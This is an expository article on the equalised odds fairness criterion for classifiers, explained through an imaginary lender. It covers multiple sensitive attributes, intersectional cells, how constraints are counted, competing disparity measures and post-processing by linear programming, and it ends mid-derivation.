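# Equalised odds with several sensitive attributes: group definitions, constraints and optimisation

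## What does equalised odds ask of a classifier?

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that sort people or things into categories using data about them. A classifier satisfies it if, among people with the same true outcome, it makes mistakes at the same rate in every social group. Most of the debate is about programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job, a university place or bail.

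*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave equalised odds its name and present definition, though educational testers had worked with similar ideas in the 1960s and 1970s. The same year, ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. However, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so COMPAS treated the two groups alike by that measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the later literature to the dispute over COMPAS.

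### The definition

Suppose a lender uses a classifier to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Each applicant's true outcome, Y, is 1 if they repay and 0 if they default. The prediction, Ŷ, is also 1 or 0, and the lender approves applicants whose prediction is 1. The sensitive attribute, A, is a characteristic on which the classifier's errors should not depend. Here A is age, and for now it has only two values, younger and older.

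Two rates describe how the classifier treats a group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the group's repayers whom the lender approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its defaulters whom the lender approves. Neither is a share of all applicants, which matters a good deal below. (Some work on credit counts default as the positive outcome, and the names of the two errors then change places.)

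Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the condition that the prediction Ŷ is independent of the sensitive attribute A, given the true outcome Y. For example, if someone knows whether a loan applicant repays, learning the applicant's age group does not help them guess the lender's decision. If they don't know this, age group may help a lot, because repayment can vary with age and good predictions correlate with repayment.

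This definition covers outcomes and attributes of any kind, including continuous ones. For yes-or-no outcomes and predictions it comes down to two equalities, which must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first line equalises true positive rates and the second equalises false positive rates. The 2016 definition is still standard, though it sometimes goes by other names. For example, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls the same condition separation.

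### A lender with two groups of applicants

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives figures for an imaginary mortgage lender with 8,000 applicants. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the younger ones repay on time. These rates are unrealistically low, but the numbers are easy to follow.

| | Experienced workers | Younger workers |
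|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Repayers approved | 1,400 | 140 |
| Repayers refused | 600 | 60 |
| Defaulters approved | 1,200 | 540 |
| Defaulters refused | 2,800 | 1,260 |
| True positive rate | 1,400 / 2,000 = 70% | 140 / 200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 1,200 / 4,000 = 30% | 540 / 1,800 = 30% |
| Approval rate | 2,600 / 6,000 = 43% | 680 / 2,000 = 34% |

Both rates match, so equalised odds holds, and yet the lender approves 43% of one group and 34% of the other. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, p, which is the share of a group that repays:

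approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For experienced workers this gives 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.3, or 0.43. For younger workers it gives 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.34. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) make the same point about sex in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, where a lender can refuse men more often than women and still satisfy the criterion if women repay more often.

The table also illustrates the COMPAS dispute. Of the 2,600 experienced workers approved, 1,400 (54%) repay, compared with 140 of the 680 younger workers approved (21%). An approval is therefore much weaker evidence of repayment for a younger worker. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot in general equalise both its error rates and the evidential weight of its predictions across groups. Philosophers disagree about which of the two matters. Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia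 of Philosophy sets out, holds that fairness requires a score to carry the same evidential weight in every group. Those who prioritise error rates are more concerned with who suffers from the mistakes, especially where the group that suffers most was already disadvantaged.

### Equal opportunity and demographic parity

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is the first half of equalised odds. It requires equal true positive rates across groups and places no condition on how the classifier treats defaulters. The reasoning is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

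Demographic parity is older and simpler. It requires equal approval rates in all groups, whatever the true outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The lender in the table satisfies equal opportunity and fails demographic parity. Suppose it gets better at spotting defaulters. It treats repayers exactly as before, but approves only 400 of the experienced defaulters instead of 1,200, and 460 of the younger ones instead of 540. It now approves 1,800 of 6,000 experienced applicants and 600 of 2,000 younger ones, which is 30% of each group, so demographic parity holds. Equal opportunity also holds, since both true positive rates are still 70%. Equalised odds fails, because the false positive rates are now 10% and 26%. The improved lender breaks the criterion even though it makes fewer mistakes in both groups than the original did. Anyone who cares mainly about the number of errors will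 find that hard to accept, but the reply is that the improvement went almost wholly to the experienced group.

Could a lender satisfy equalised odds and demographic parity together? If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the formula for the approval rate gives

difference in approval rates = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two base rates. As Bargh and colleagues prove, the difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case the lender approves defaulters as readily as repayers, and might as well draw lots. Their own example is a lender that approves 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group.

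Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. First, it rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A lender who foresaw every outcome would approve 2,000 of the experienced workers (33%) and 200 of the younger ones (10%), which satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. Second, demographic parity permits careless selection in one group. The same lender could satisfy it by approving 667 younger workers at random, about nine in ten of whom would default.

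They also calculated how much profit a lender would lose under each criterion, using 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups as the sensitive attribute. Their hypothetical lender makes money on applicants whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%. It keeps 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds costs more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups, and the lender has to classify every group as poorly as it classifies the one for which the scores work worst. These percentages come from one old dataset and one rule for profit, and another lender's costs could be quite different.

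### Dependence on the true outcome

Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity require knowledge of the true outcome, which is one reason people use demographic parity as a substitute. A lender finds out who repays only among the people it approves, a problem that researchers call selective labels. The table counts 1,260 younger defaulters whom the lender refused, but a real lender would know them only as refused applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two readings, in which each refused applicant either has an outcome that nobody observes or has no outcome at all, because repayment happens only once there is a loan. Rates calculated from past approvals alone can mislead, since approved applicants are not typical of everyone who applied. The paper predicts the missing outcomes and then analyses how errors in those predictions distort the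 measured fairness.

Even with perfect records, the rates alone do not show why they differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of scoring applicants. One score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. The other uses only wealth, which in the example determines the chance of repayment and is unevenly distributed between the groups. Most people would judge the two scores differently. Yet Hardt and colleagues construct versions of them in which the outcome, the attribute and the score have the same joint distribution. Both versions violate equalised odds, and no test that uses only those three variables can tell them apart. They conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate but does not prove unfairness, and that satisfying the criterion does not prove fairness.

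### Where to intervene

Removing the sensitive attribute from the data is not enough, because other features often reveal it. Removing it can also make predictions worse for particular groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform whose models exclude race and gender. They found that the models overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers.

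Developers can act at three points to meet a criterion such as equalised odds. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some people's records more weight. In-processing changes the training itself, so that the classifier learns both to be accurate and to meet the criterion. Post-processing adjusts the finished classifier's outputs, usually by setting a different approval threshold for each group. In the simplest case, solving a small linear programme gives the best adjustment. Pre-processing was the most common approach among the GitHub projects that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined, with 37.9% using it and 17.2% using post-processing.

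Which method works best is less settled than textbooks suggest. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared methods using 11,000 models on six tabular datasets. Adjusting the outputs of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method tested, at every level of fairness. This result conflicts with the usual view, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

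But post-processing must fail in some cases. Woodworth and colleagues describe one in which the sensitive attribute predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature does. Training for accuracy alone then produces a classifier that uses the attribute and ignores the feature, and no later adjustment can recover the feature's information. Cruz and Hardt did not see this failure in their data, but they did not test images or text. Post-processing also has a legal problem. Coots and colleagues note that adding race and gender to the platform's risk models would have corrected the errors but broken US fair-lending law, and thresholds that differ by group would presumably meet the same objection.

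### Gap and tolerance

Requiring exactly equal rates is too strict for real data. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which a sample contains two repayers from one group and three from another. The first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates match only if the lender approves all five repayers or none. Larger samples make it easier to match the rates, but rates that match in a sample are almost never exactly equal in the whole population.

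Practical versions of the criterion therefore allow some difference. The gap in a rate is the largest difference between any two groups, and the tolerance, α, is the largest gap that the constraint allows. A classifier satisfies approximate equalised odds if, for every pair of groups a and b,

|TPRₐ − TPR_b| ≤ α and |FPRₐ − FPR_b| ≤ α

Cruz and Hardt use this form for any number of groups. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring and reducing such disparities, reports the larger of the two gaps. The improved lender above has a gap of 0 in the true positive rate and 0.156 in the false positive rate, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and fails with one of 0.1. The definition does not determine which tolerance is right.

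It matters that the tolerance applies to rates within each group and not to shares of all applicants. The 200 younger repayers are 2.5% of the 8,000 people in the table. If the lender refused all of them, their true positive rate would fall from 70% to zero, but no share of the whole pool would change by more than 2.5 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.05 on such shares might allow it. Woodworth and colleagues chose conditional rates for this reason, and add that the choice gives developers an incentive to collect enough data on minorities.

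So far the lender has recorded one attribute with two values. A real lender might have to consider sex (two values), race (five values) and age (three bands). Should the rates match between women and men, between races and between age bands, each taken separately, or also between finer groups such as Black women over 60?

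## Which groups count when there are several attributes, and how many constraints follow?

The lender can apply equalised odds to coarse groups, fine groups or both. The choice matters because a classifier can satisfy the coarse version perfectly and still treat some fine groups as badly as possible.

### Three families of groups

A marginal group is everyone who shares one value of a single attribute, such as all women. The lender has 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 marginal groups, and each applicant belongs to three of them. Equalised odds for marginal groups requires equal error rates within each attribute separately, between women and men, across the five races, and across the three age bands.

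A cell is a group of people who have the same value on every attribute, such as Black women over 60. The lender has 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 cells, and each applicant belongs to exactly one. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) applies equalised odds to cells by letting A stand for the whole combination of attributes. The definition stays the same, but sex, race and age become one attribute with 30 values.

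A subgroup class is a family of groups that some rule defines. One natural rule is to either name a value for each attribute or leave that attribute open. "Black women over 60" names three values, "Black women" names two and "women" names one. This class contains 71 groups: the 10 marginal groups, the 31 groups that name exactly two attributes and the 30 cells.

These families have no settled names. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) calls them independent, intersectional and gerrymandering groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms marginal and intersectional fairness, and its intersectional groups include those that leave some attributes unspecified.

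Other rules give much larger classes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, used 18 sensitive attributes and considered every group that a linear threshold rule can pick out. Such a rule gives each attribute a weight, adds up a person's total and includes everyone whose total passes a cut-off. Němeček and colleagues mostly prefer named combinations, because a linear rule may pick out parts of several groups together, which makes it harder to see who is at a disadvantage and to design a remedy. Both approaches need to limit the class because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

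### Fair by race, fair by sex, unfair to the cells

Kearns and colleagues give the standard example of what marginal groups can miss. Suppose race and sex have two values each, the four cells are equally large, and half the people in every cell repay. The lender approves all the Black men and all the white women, and nobody else. Each approval rate below applies to both repayers and defaulters.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
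|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The gap is zero between the races and zero between the sexes. Across the cells it is 1, the largest possible.

This lender ignores repayment, but a useful classifier can have the same fault. Suppose it approves 90% of repayers among Black men and white women, 50% of repayers among Black women and white men, and 10% of defaulters in every cell. The true positive rate is still 70% and the false positive rate is 10% for each race and each sex.

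Kearns and colleagues call the problem fairness gerrymandering and stress that it can arise by accident. They found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

The best-known real case is less symmetrical. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, reports error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women, 1.7% to 7.1% for white women, 0.7% to 12.0% for Black men and at most 0.3% for white men. Comparing women with men, or darker with lighter skin, would have revealed a problem but understated it, because each comparison averages the Black women's results with those of a group the programs classified much more accurately.

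### From cells to marginal groups

Equality across cells does guarantee equality across marginal groups. The true positive rate for women is a weighted average of the rates in the 15 cells that contain women:

TPR(women) = Σ w_c × TPR_c, where w_c is cell c's share of all the women who repay

The weights add up to 1, so if every cell has the rate t, any group made of whole cells, such as women, also has the rate t.

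The same argument works for false positive rates, with shares of defaulters as the weights. It also works when the lender allows a tolerance. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of its terms, so the gap between two marginal groups cannot exceed the largest gap between cells. If the cells differ by at most 0.05, so do the marginal groups.

This guarantee holds even under Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups merge. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) shows this with invented university admissions. Within race 1, the university admits 93.1% of applicants of gender A and 86.7% of those of gender B. Within race 2, it admits 73.0% and 68.8%. Gender A does better in both races but worse overall, at 78.0% against 82.6%, because three quarters of its applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission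 rates. The overall gap between genders is 4.6 percentage points, well under the 24.4 points between the highest and lowest admission rates among the four combinations of race and gender.

Yang and colleagues prove the general result for the broad class of quasi-convex violation measures, under which a merged group's violation is never larger than the largest among its parts. They also prove that equal rates across marginal groups do not imply equal rates across cells. Equal rates across all 71 groups do, because those groups include the cells. For marginal groups alone, only further assumptions about how the attributes are related can limit the gaps between cells.

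### Counting the constraints

With 30 cells there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Equalised odds requires the cells in each pair to match on two rates, which makes 870 equalities. Most are redundant, because if one cell matches a second and the second matches a third, the first must match the third. Matching the other 29 cells to one reference cell is enough, and takes 29 equalities for each rate, or 58 in total.

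A tolerance α turns each equality into two inequalities, because the difference may not exceed α in either direction. Comparing every cell with one reference cell, called anchoring, therefore gives 2 × 58 = 116 inequalities, while comparing all pairs gives 1,740. With a tolerance, the two sets of constraints are no longer equivalent, because two cells can each be within α of the reference but differ from each other by as much as 2α.

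For marginal groups, each rate needs one equality for sex, four for race and two for age, so the lender has 14 independent equalities across both rates, 44 fewer than for the cells. The cells' true positive rates can therefore vary in 22 independent ways without changing any marginal rate, and so can their false positive rates. With two binary attributes, there is only one such way per rate, which is the pattern in the example of Black men and white women.

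For p attributes with K₁, K₂, …, K_p values, the general formulas are:

| | Formula | The lender | Ten binary attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal groups | K₁ + K₂ + … + K_p | 10 | 20 |
| Cells (G) | K₁ × K₂ × … × K_p | 30 | 1,024 |
| Groups if attributes may stay open | (K₁ + 1) × … × (K_p + 1) − 1 | 71 | 59,048 |
| Pairwise equalities across cells | G(G − 1) | 870 | 1,047,552 |
| Independent equalities across cells | 2(G − 1) | 58 | 2,046 |
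| One-sided inequalities with anchoring | 4(G − 1) | 116 | 4,092 |
| Independent equalities for marginal groups | 2[(K₁ − 1) + … + (K_p − 1)] | 14 | 20 |

Each extra binary attribute doubles the number of cells and roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but adds only two equalities for marginal groups. The formulas assume that every cell contains at least one repayer and one defaulter. If a cell lacks either, it has no rate to compare for that outcome, and the corresponding constraint drops out.

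Realistic lists of attributes quickly produce many groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a European audit with three binary attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That makes 2,592 cells, not counting age. By the formulas above, equalised odds would then involve 6.7 million pairwise equalities, of which 5,182 are independent.

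Papers often give different counts for what looks like the same problem, usually because they count different things. Kearns and colleagues say that d attributes produce 2^d groups, which is the number of cells when every attribute is binary. It is also the number of ways to choose which attributes to mention, if each has only one value of interest. Yang and colleagues give 3^d for groups that may leave attributes open, since each binary attribute can then take either value or be left open. Their total includes the group of everybody, which leaves every attribute open. Foulds and colleagues exclude that group and sum over the number of attributes named, which gives 3^d − 1 for binary attributes.

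Other differences come from counting comparisons instead of groups. If there are p groups, comparing each with the whole population takes p comparisons per rate, and Himmelreich and colleagues state the typical definition of fairness in this form. If every group is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows with p². Foulds and colleagues, however, use p for the number of attributes.

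### Difference, ratio and size

When the rates differ, the lender needs to measure by how much. The simplest measure is the gap, which is the largest difference between any two rates. Yu and colleagues compute the gap in true positive rates across cells.

A score of zero on their second measure does not by itself establish equalised odds. The measure adds each cell's true positive rate to its false positive rate, takes the difference between the highest and lowest totals, and halves it. If one cell has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and another has 60% and 40%, both totals are 100% and the measure is zero, although each rate differs by 30 percentage points.

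A second approach uses ratios. US guidelines on employment discrimination treat a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Foulds and colleagues extended this rule to cells under the name differential fairness. It requires, for every pair of cells and every outcome,

e^(−ε) ≤ (rate in one cell) / (rate in the other) ≤ e^ε

An ε of zero means equal rates, and the 80% rule corresponds to an ε of 0.22. This bound compares the rates at which a classifier gives each outcome, so it is close to demographic parity. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) apply the same bound to true positive rates and false positive rates, and their version of equalised odds requires both bounds to hold. They also prove that a bound on the cells also holds for the groups formed by any subset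 of the attributes.

A third approach takes account of how many people are in a group. For false positive rates, Kearns and colleagues require that

P(group and default) × |FPR of everyone − FPR of the group| ≤ γ

for every group in the class. The first factor is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and default. Multiplied by the number of applicants, the left side is a number of people: how many more or fewer of the group's defaulters the lender approves than it would at the average rate.

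These measures can give completely different results. The table compares four imaginary lenders, each with two groups of repayers. The last column takes the group approved less often and multiplies its share of all repayers by the difference between its approval rate and the average rate.

| Lender | True positive rates | Less-approved group's share of repayers | Difference | Ratio | Size-weighted violation |
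|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% and 60% | 50% | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| B | 45% and 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.038 |
| C | 5% and 1% | 50% | 0.04 | 5 | 0.010 |
| D | 80% and 10% | 1% | 0.70 | 8 | 0.007 |

Lender C is the fairest by difference, A and B tie by ratio, and D is the fairest by the size-weighted measure, even though D refuses nine in ten minority applicants who would repay.

The difference in rates works poorly when the rates are low. C's gap is only 4 percentage points, so it would pass with a tolerance of 0.05, but repayers in one group are five times as likely to get a loan as those in the other. The same problem arises with false positive rates, which are low in any good classifier.

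The ratio fixes that, but it is the same for A and B, even though B approves half as many repayers in both groups. Making a classifier worse for everyone in this way is called levelling down. B even counts as fairer than A when measured by the plain difference. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) proposes a score that combines the ratio, or another relative measure, with the absolute performance for the worst-off group.

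Ratios also depend on which outcome the lender counts. If it approves 99% of the repayers in one cell and 90% in another, the ratio of approval rates is 1.1, which meets the 80% rule. But repayers in the second cell are ten times as likely to be refused. Morina and colleagues' version counts only approvals, while Foulds and colleagues' version covers every outcome. In the admissions example, the largest ratio is 1.35 for admission rates and 4.5 for rejection rates, and the larger ratio determines ε.

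If a cell's rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the counts, but in small cells the result can depend mostly on the constant. For example, a small cell might have two repayers, both refused, while a large cell has a true positive rate of 70%. Adding 1 to each count gives the small cell an estimated rate of 25% and a ratio of 2.8. Adding 0.1 gives 4.5% and a ratio of 15. For this reason, Němeček and colleagues consider differential fairness uninformative when there are many attributes.

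The size-weighted measure has the most serious drawback for minorities, because the measured violation shrinks with the size of the group. Lender D's rates come from an example by Foulds and colleagues, who vary the size of the minority and keep its treatment fixed. The weighted violation is 0.175 when the minority is 50% of the population, 0.063 when it is 10% and 0.007 when it is 1%. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a limit of 0.01 gives essentially no protection to a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, since a classifier could be wrong about every member and still pass.

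They add that the measure rewards a developer for having little data on a minority. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for some group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted violation is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more records until the group makes up 20%, the violation rises to 0.14, although the classifier has not changed. Woodworth and colleagues chose unweighted rates partly to create the opposite incentive.

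Kearns and colleagues weight by group size because the rate of a tiny group cannot be estimated reliably, and sampling error matters much less once that rate is multiplied by the group's small share. Weighting can also be defended morally, on the grounds that reducing unfairness for a large group does more good in total. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge this argument but do not share it. The weighted measure is also fairly intuitive. Němeček and colleagues prove that, for approval rates, it is greatest for the group whose share of the approved applicants differs most from its share of the refused ones. The same holds for false positive rates if only defaulters are considered.

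Weighting by size also means that a limit on the violation in every cell no longer guarantees the same limit for marginal groups. If each of the 15 cells of women has a weighted violation of 0.01 in the same direction, women as a group have a weighted violation of 0.15. A lender that uses this measure must therefore check all 71 groups, as Foulds and colleagues note, while one that uses differences or ratios needs to check only the 30 cells.

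All these measures report only the worst case, so a lender with one badly treated cell can have the same gap as a lender with fifteen. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that pairwise comparisons can obscure important information as the number of groups grows. One alternative, *MIFair* (2026), uses mutual information, which measures how much the combination of attributes reveals about the classifier's behaviour. It reflects every cell and is zero only when there is no dependence. But it is an average over people, so small cells again have little effect on it.

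The worst case may also be due to chance. With 30 cells, some tiny, the highest and lowest rates will often differ a good deal even if the classifier treats everyone alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. If a cell is 10 points below everyone else and the confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 16 points, the score is 4 points. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. A score of zero can therefore mean that a cell is treated equally or that it has too few people to tell.

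For most lenders, a table of each cell's size and two rates would be more informative than any of these numbers. But training and regulation tend to need a single number, and of these, the largest difference follows most directly from the definition of equalised odds.

### Does equality across cells capture intersectionality?

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in the 1980s. She argued that racism and sexism can combine to harm Black women in ways that neither explains alone. Computer scientists adopted the word for fairness across groups defined by combinations of attributes, but some philosophers and lawyers think this usage leaves out her idea.

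Kong first objects that comparing cells directs attention to people's attributes and away from oppression. The face classifiers did badly on Black women because the training images were mostly of white people and men. That reflected who collected the images, who worked at the companies and whose faces seemed typical to them. Equalising the error rates would change none of this. Kong is right about this limit of a statistical criterion, but it is no reason to stop measuring error rates in each cell, since people discovered the problem with the face classifiers through such measurements.

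Kong then presents a dilemma about which attributes to include. Thirty binary attributes produce more than a billion cells, most of them empty. A developer who keeps adding attributes ends up comparing individuals, while one who stops earlier has to choose which groups deserve protection, and that choice may be as arbitrary as looking only at race. Using the legally protected attributes would settle the matter in practice, but Kong replies that the law has been slow to recognise some attributes, such as sexual orientation and gender identity. Some groups are also missing from the data. Operators of US airport body scanners must select "male" or "female", so an audit of their records could not compare false alarm rates for nonbinary travellers.

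The dilemma is real, but it applies to any finite list of protected groups, including one that contains only race. In principle, adding an attribute never removes protection from anyone, because equality across cells implies equality across marginal groups. The dilemma does show that someone has to justify the list on moral or political grounds, because it cannot be justified by mathematics alone.

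Kong's last objection is that equality is not the same as fairness. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme, which admits a third of each group, or 10 of the men and 1 of the women. Kong argues that in a field that has long excluded Black women, it may be fairer to admit two or all three of them. Kong's paper is mostly about equal approval rates, but equalised odds would not satisfy Kong either. Equalised odds allows admission rates to differ only because the true outcomes differ, and it forbids favouring qualified Black women over equally qualified white men.

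Foulds and colleagues prefer equal outcomes to equal error rates for a related reason. Equalised odds takes the record of who repaid as given, and they think differences in repayment often result from poverty and discrimination. Readers who agree will find equalised odds too weak however finely it divides people, unlike those who think a lender should respond to the actual chance of repayment. Kong accepts that equality across cells is a step forward.

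Kanubala and Valera (2025) make a more specific criticism in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*. They distinguish additive discrimination, in which a Black woman suffers one disadvantage for her race and another for her sex, from discrimination that arises only from the combination. The distinction matters in law because many legal systems have difficulty with claims that cannot be divided into separate grounds. In the Irish case *Parris v Trinity College Dublin*, the disadvantage came only from the combination of age and sexual orientation.

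For two binary attributes, they measure the non-additive part with an interaction term, where r is a cell's rate of favourable decisions:

interaction = r(Black women) − r(white women) − r(Black men) + r(white men)

If being Black lowers the rate by the same amount for women as for men, the term is zero.

To test whether existing metrics detect this kind of discrimination, Kanubala and Valera generated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each. Half the applicants are women and half are Black. Education, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration also affect the decision. The datasets differ in how strongly sex, race and their product influence the outcome:

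| Dataset | Sex | Race | Sex × race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

They applied four metrics to the decisions, including ratio and size-weighted ones. All four were close to zero for the dataset without bias, then rose in order through the single-attribute, intersectional, additive and compounded datasets. They also trained a logistic regression on three quarters of each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions, among them ratios of true and false positive rates. These scores were also higher where there was additive bias. They conclude that the metrics respond more to additive than to intersectional discrimination and cannot be used to tell the two apart.

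The second half of that conclusion is right, because a metric that measures only the size of a gap cannot identify its cause, and quite different patterns can produce the same score. The first half is less convincing. These metrics depend only on the cells' rates and sizes, so a lower score for the intersectional dataset means that its gaps were smaller on that metric. Every metric also rose steadily when Kanubala and Valera strengthened the interaction while keeping the separate effects at zero.

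Their intersectional dataset also does not meet their own definition of intersectional discrimination, which requires the average for all women and the average for all Black applicants to stay the same. The product of sex and race is 1 only for Black women, so any effect on them also shifts both averages. The lender that approves only Black men and white women does meet the definition, because race and sex have no separate effect and the interaction term is −2, as far from zero as it can be. The largest difference across cells is then 1, its maximum, so this measure detects purely intersectional discrimination.

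More generally, if all four cells have the same rate r, the interaction term is r − r − r + r = 0. Equality across cells therefore rules out both additive and non-additive discrimination, as far as either can be detected from the chosen rates. With a tolerance of α, the term lies between −2α and 2α, because it is the difference between two gaps of at most α each. A lender can calculate the interaction from the cells' rates to find out which kind of discrimination it has, provided each cell has enough applicants to estimate its rate.

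## Can one classifier satisfy every constraint, and at what cost?

A classifier can easily satisfy all 58 independent equalities at once. A lender that approves everybody has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100% in every cell. If it refuses everybody, both rates are zero. A lottery also gives every cell the same two rates. These policies satisfy equalised odds for any number of cells, but they use none of what the lender knows about its applicants. The important question is how much accuracy a useful classifier loses when it has to meet the same constraints.

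### The rates a group can reach

Hardt and colleagues treat this as a geometry problem. They plot a classifier's results for each group as a single point, (FPR, TPR), in a square with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Perfect prediction is the top left corner, (0, 1), and lotteries lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

The lender can move a group's point without retraining the classifier if it adds some chance to its decisions. Suppose it approves members of group g with probability u_g if the classifier predicts repayment, and with probability v_g if the classifier predicts default. The group's new rates are

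TPR′_g = u_g × TPR_g + v_g × (1 − TPR_g)

FPR′_g = u_g × FPR_g + v_g × (1 − FPR_g)

The lender follows the classifier when u_g = 1 and v_g = 0, and does the opposite when u_g = 0 and v_g = 1. It approves everybody when both are 1 and nobody when both are 0. These four choices are the corners of a parallelogram, and intermediate probabilities reach every point inside it. No choice of probabilities reaches a point outside the parallelogram, because randomising adds no information about who will repay.

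Equalised odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, so the lender needs a pair of rates that lies in every group's parallelogram. Every parallelogram contains the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, so a lottery that approves all applicants with the same probability always satisfies equalised odds.

### A linear programme for any number of groups

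Finding the best common point is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even when it is large. Let c be the cost of approving a defaulter and 1 − c the cost of refusing a repayer. For G groups, the lender minimises

Σ_g [ c × P(default, g) × FPR′_g + (1 − c) × P(repay, g) × (1 − TPR′_g) ]

subject to

TPR′_g = TPR′_1 and FPR′_g = FPR′_1 for g = 2, …, G

with every u_g and v_g between 0 and 1. Hardt and colleagues write this out for two groups and note that it extends directly to more. There are 2G unknown probabilities and 2(G − 1) equalities, or 60 and 58 for the lender with 30 cells. The difference is always two, because the lender is really choosing only the shared true positive rate and the shared false positive rate. It needs to know each cell's size, repayment rate and two error rates, though in small cells it may estimate these badly.

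Allowing a tolerance turns the equalities into inequalities, and the problem stays linear. Morina and colleagues prove that it also stays linear when the limits are on the ratio between cells' rates. They tried the method on Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Two sexes, two age bands and five races gave 20 cells. Randomising some predictions raised the error rate on the training data only from 14.16% to 14.23%.

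That is a small loss of accuracy, but the limit was very loose. It allowed the rate in one cell to be 8.6 times the rate in another, although the estimated ratio between the original false positive rates was 400 times as large. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how much accuracy would be lost if the rates had to be nearly equal. Randomising may also be unacceptable, for instance in court. When Morina and colleagues changed only each cell's approval threshold, without randomising, the error rate rose to 15.4%.

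### One small cell and a large loss

Requiring nearly equal error rates across cells can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants and half the people in every cell repay. In every cell but one, the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.90, so it classifies 90% of people correctly. In the remaining cell, which contains 2% of the applicants, the rates are 0.30 and 0.70, and it classifies 70% correctly. Overall accuracy is 89.6%.

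The small cell's parallelogram lies entirely inside the others, so it is also the common region. When half of all applicants repay, accuracy is

1/2 + (TPR − FPR) / 2

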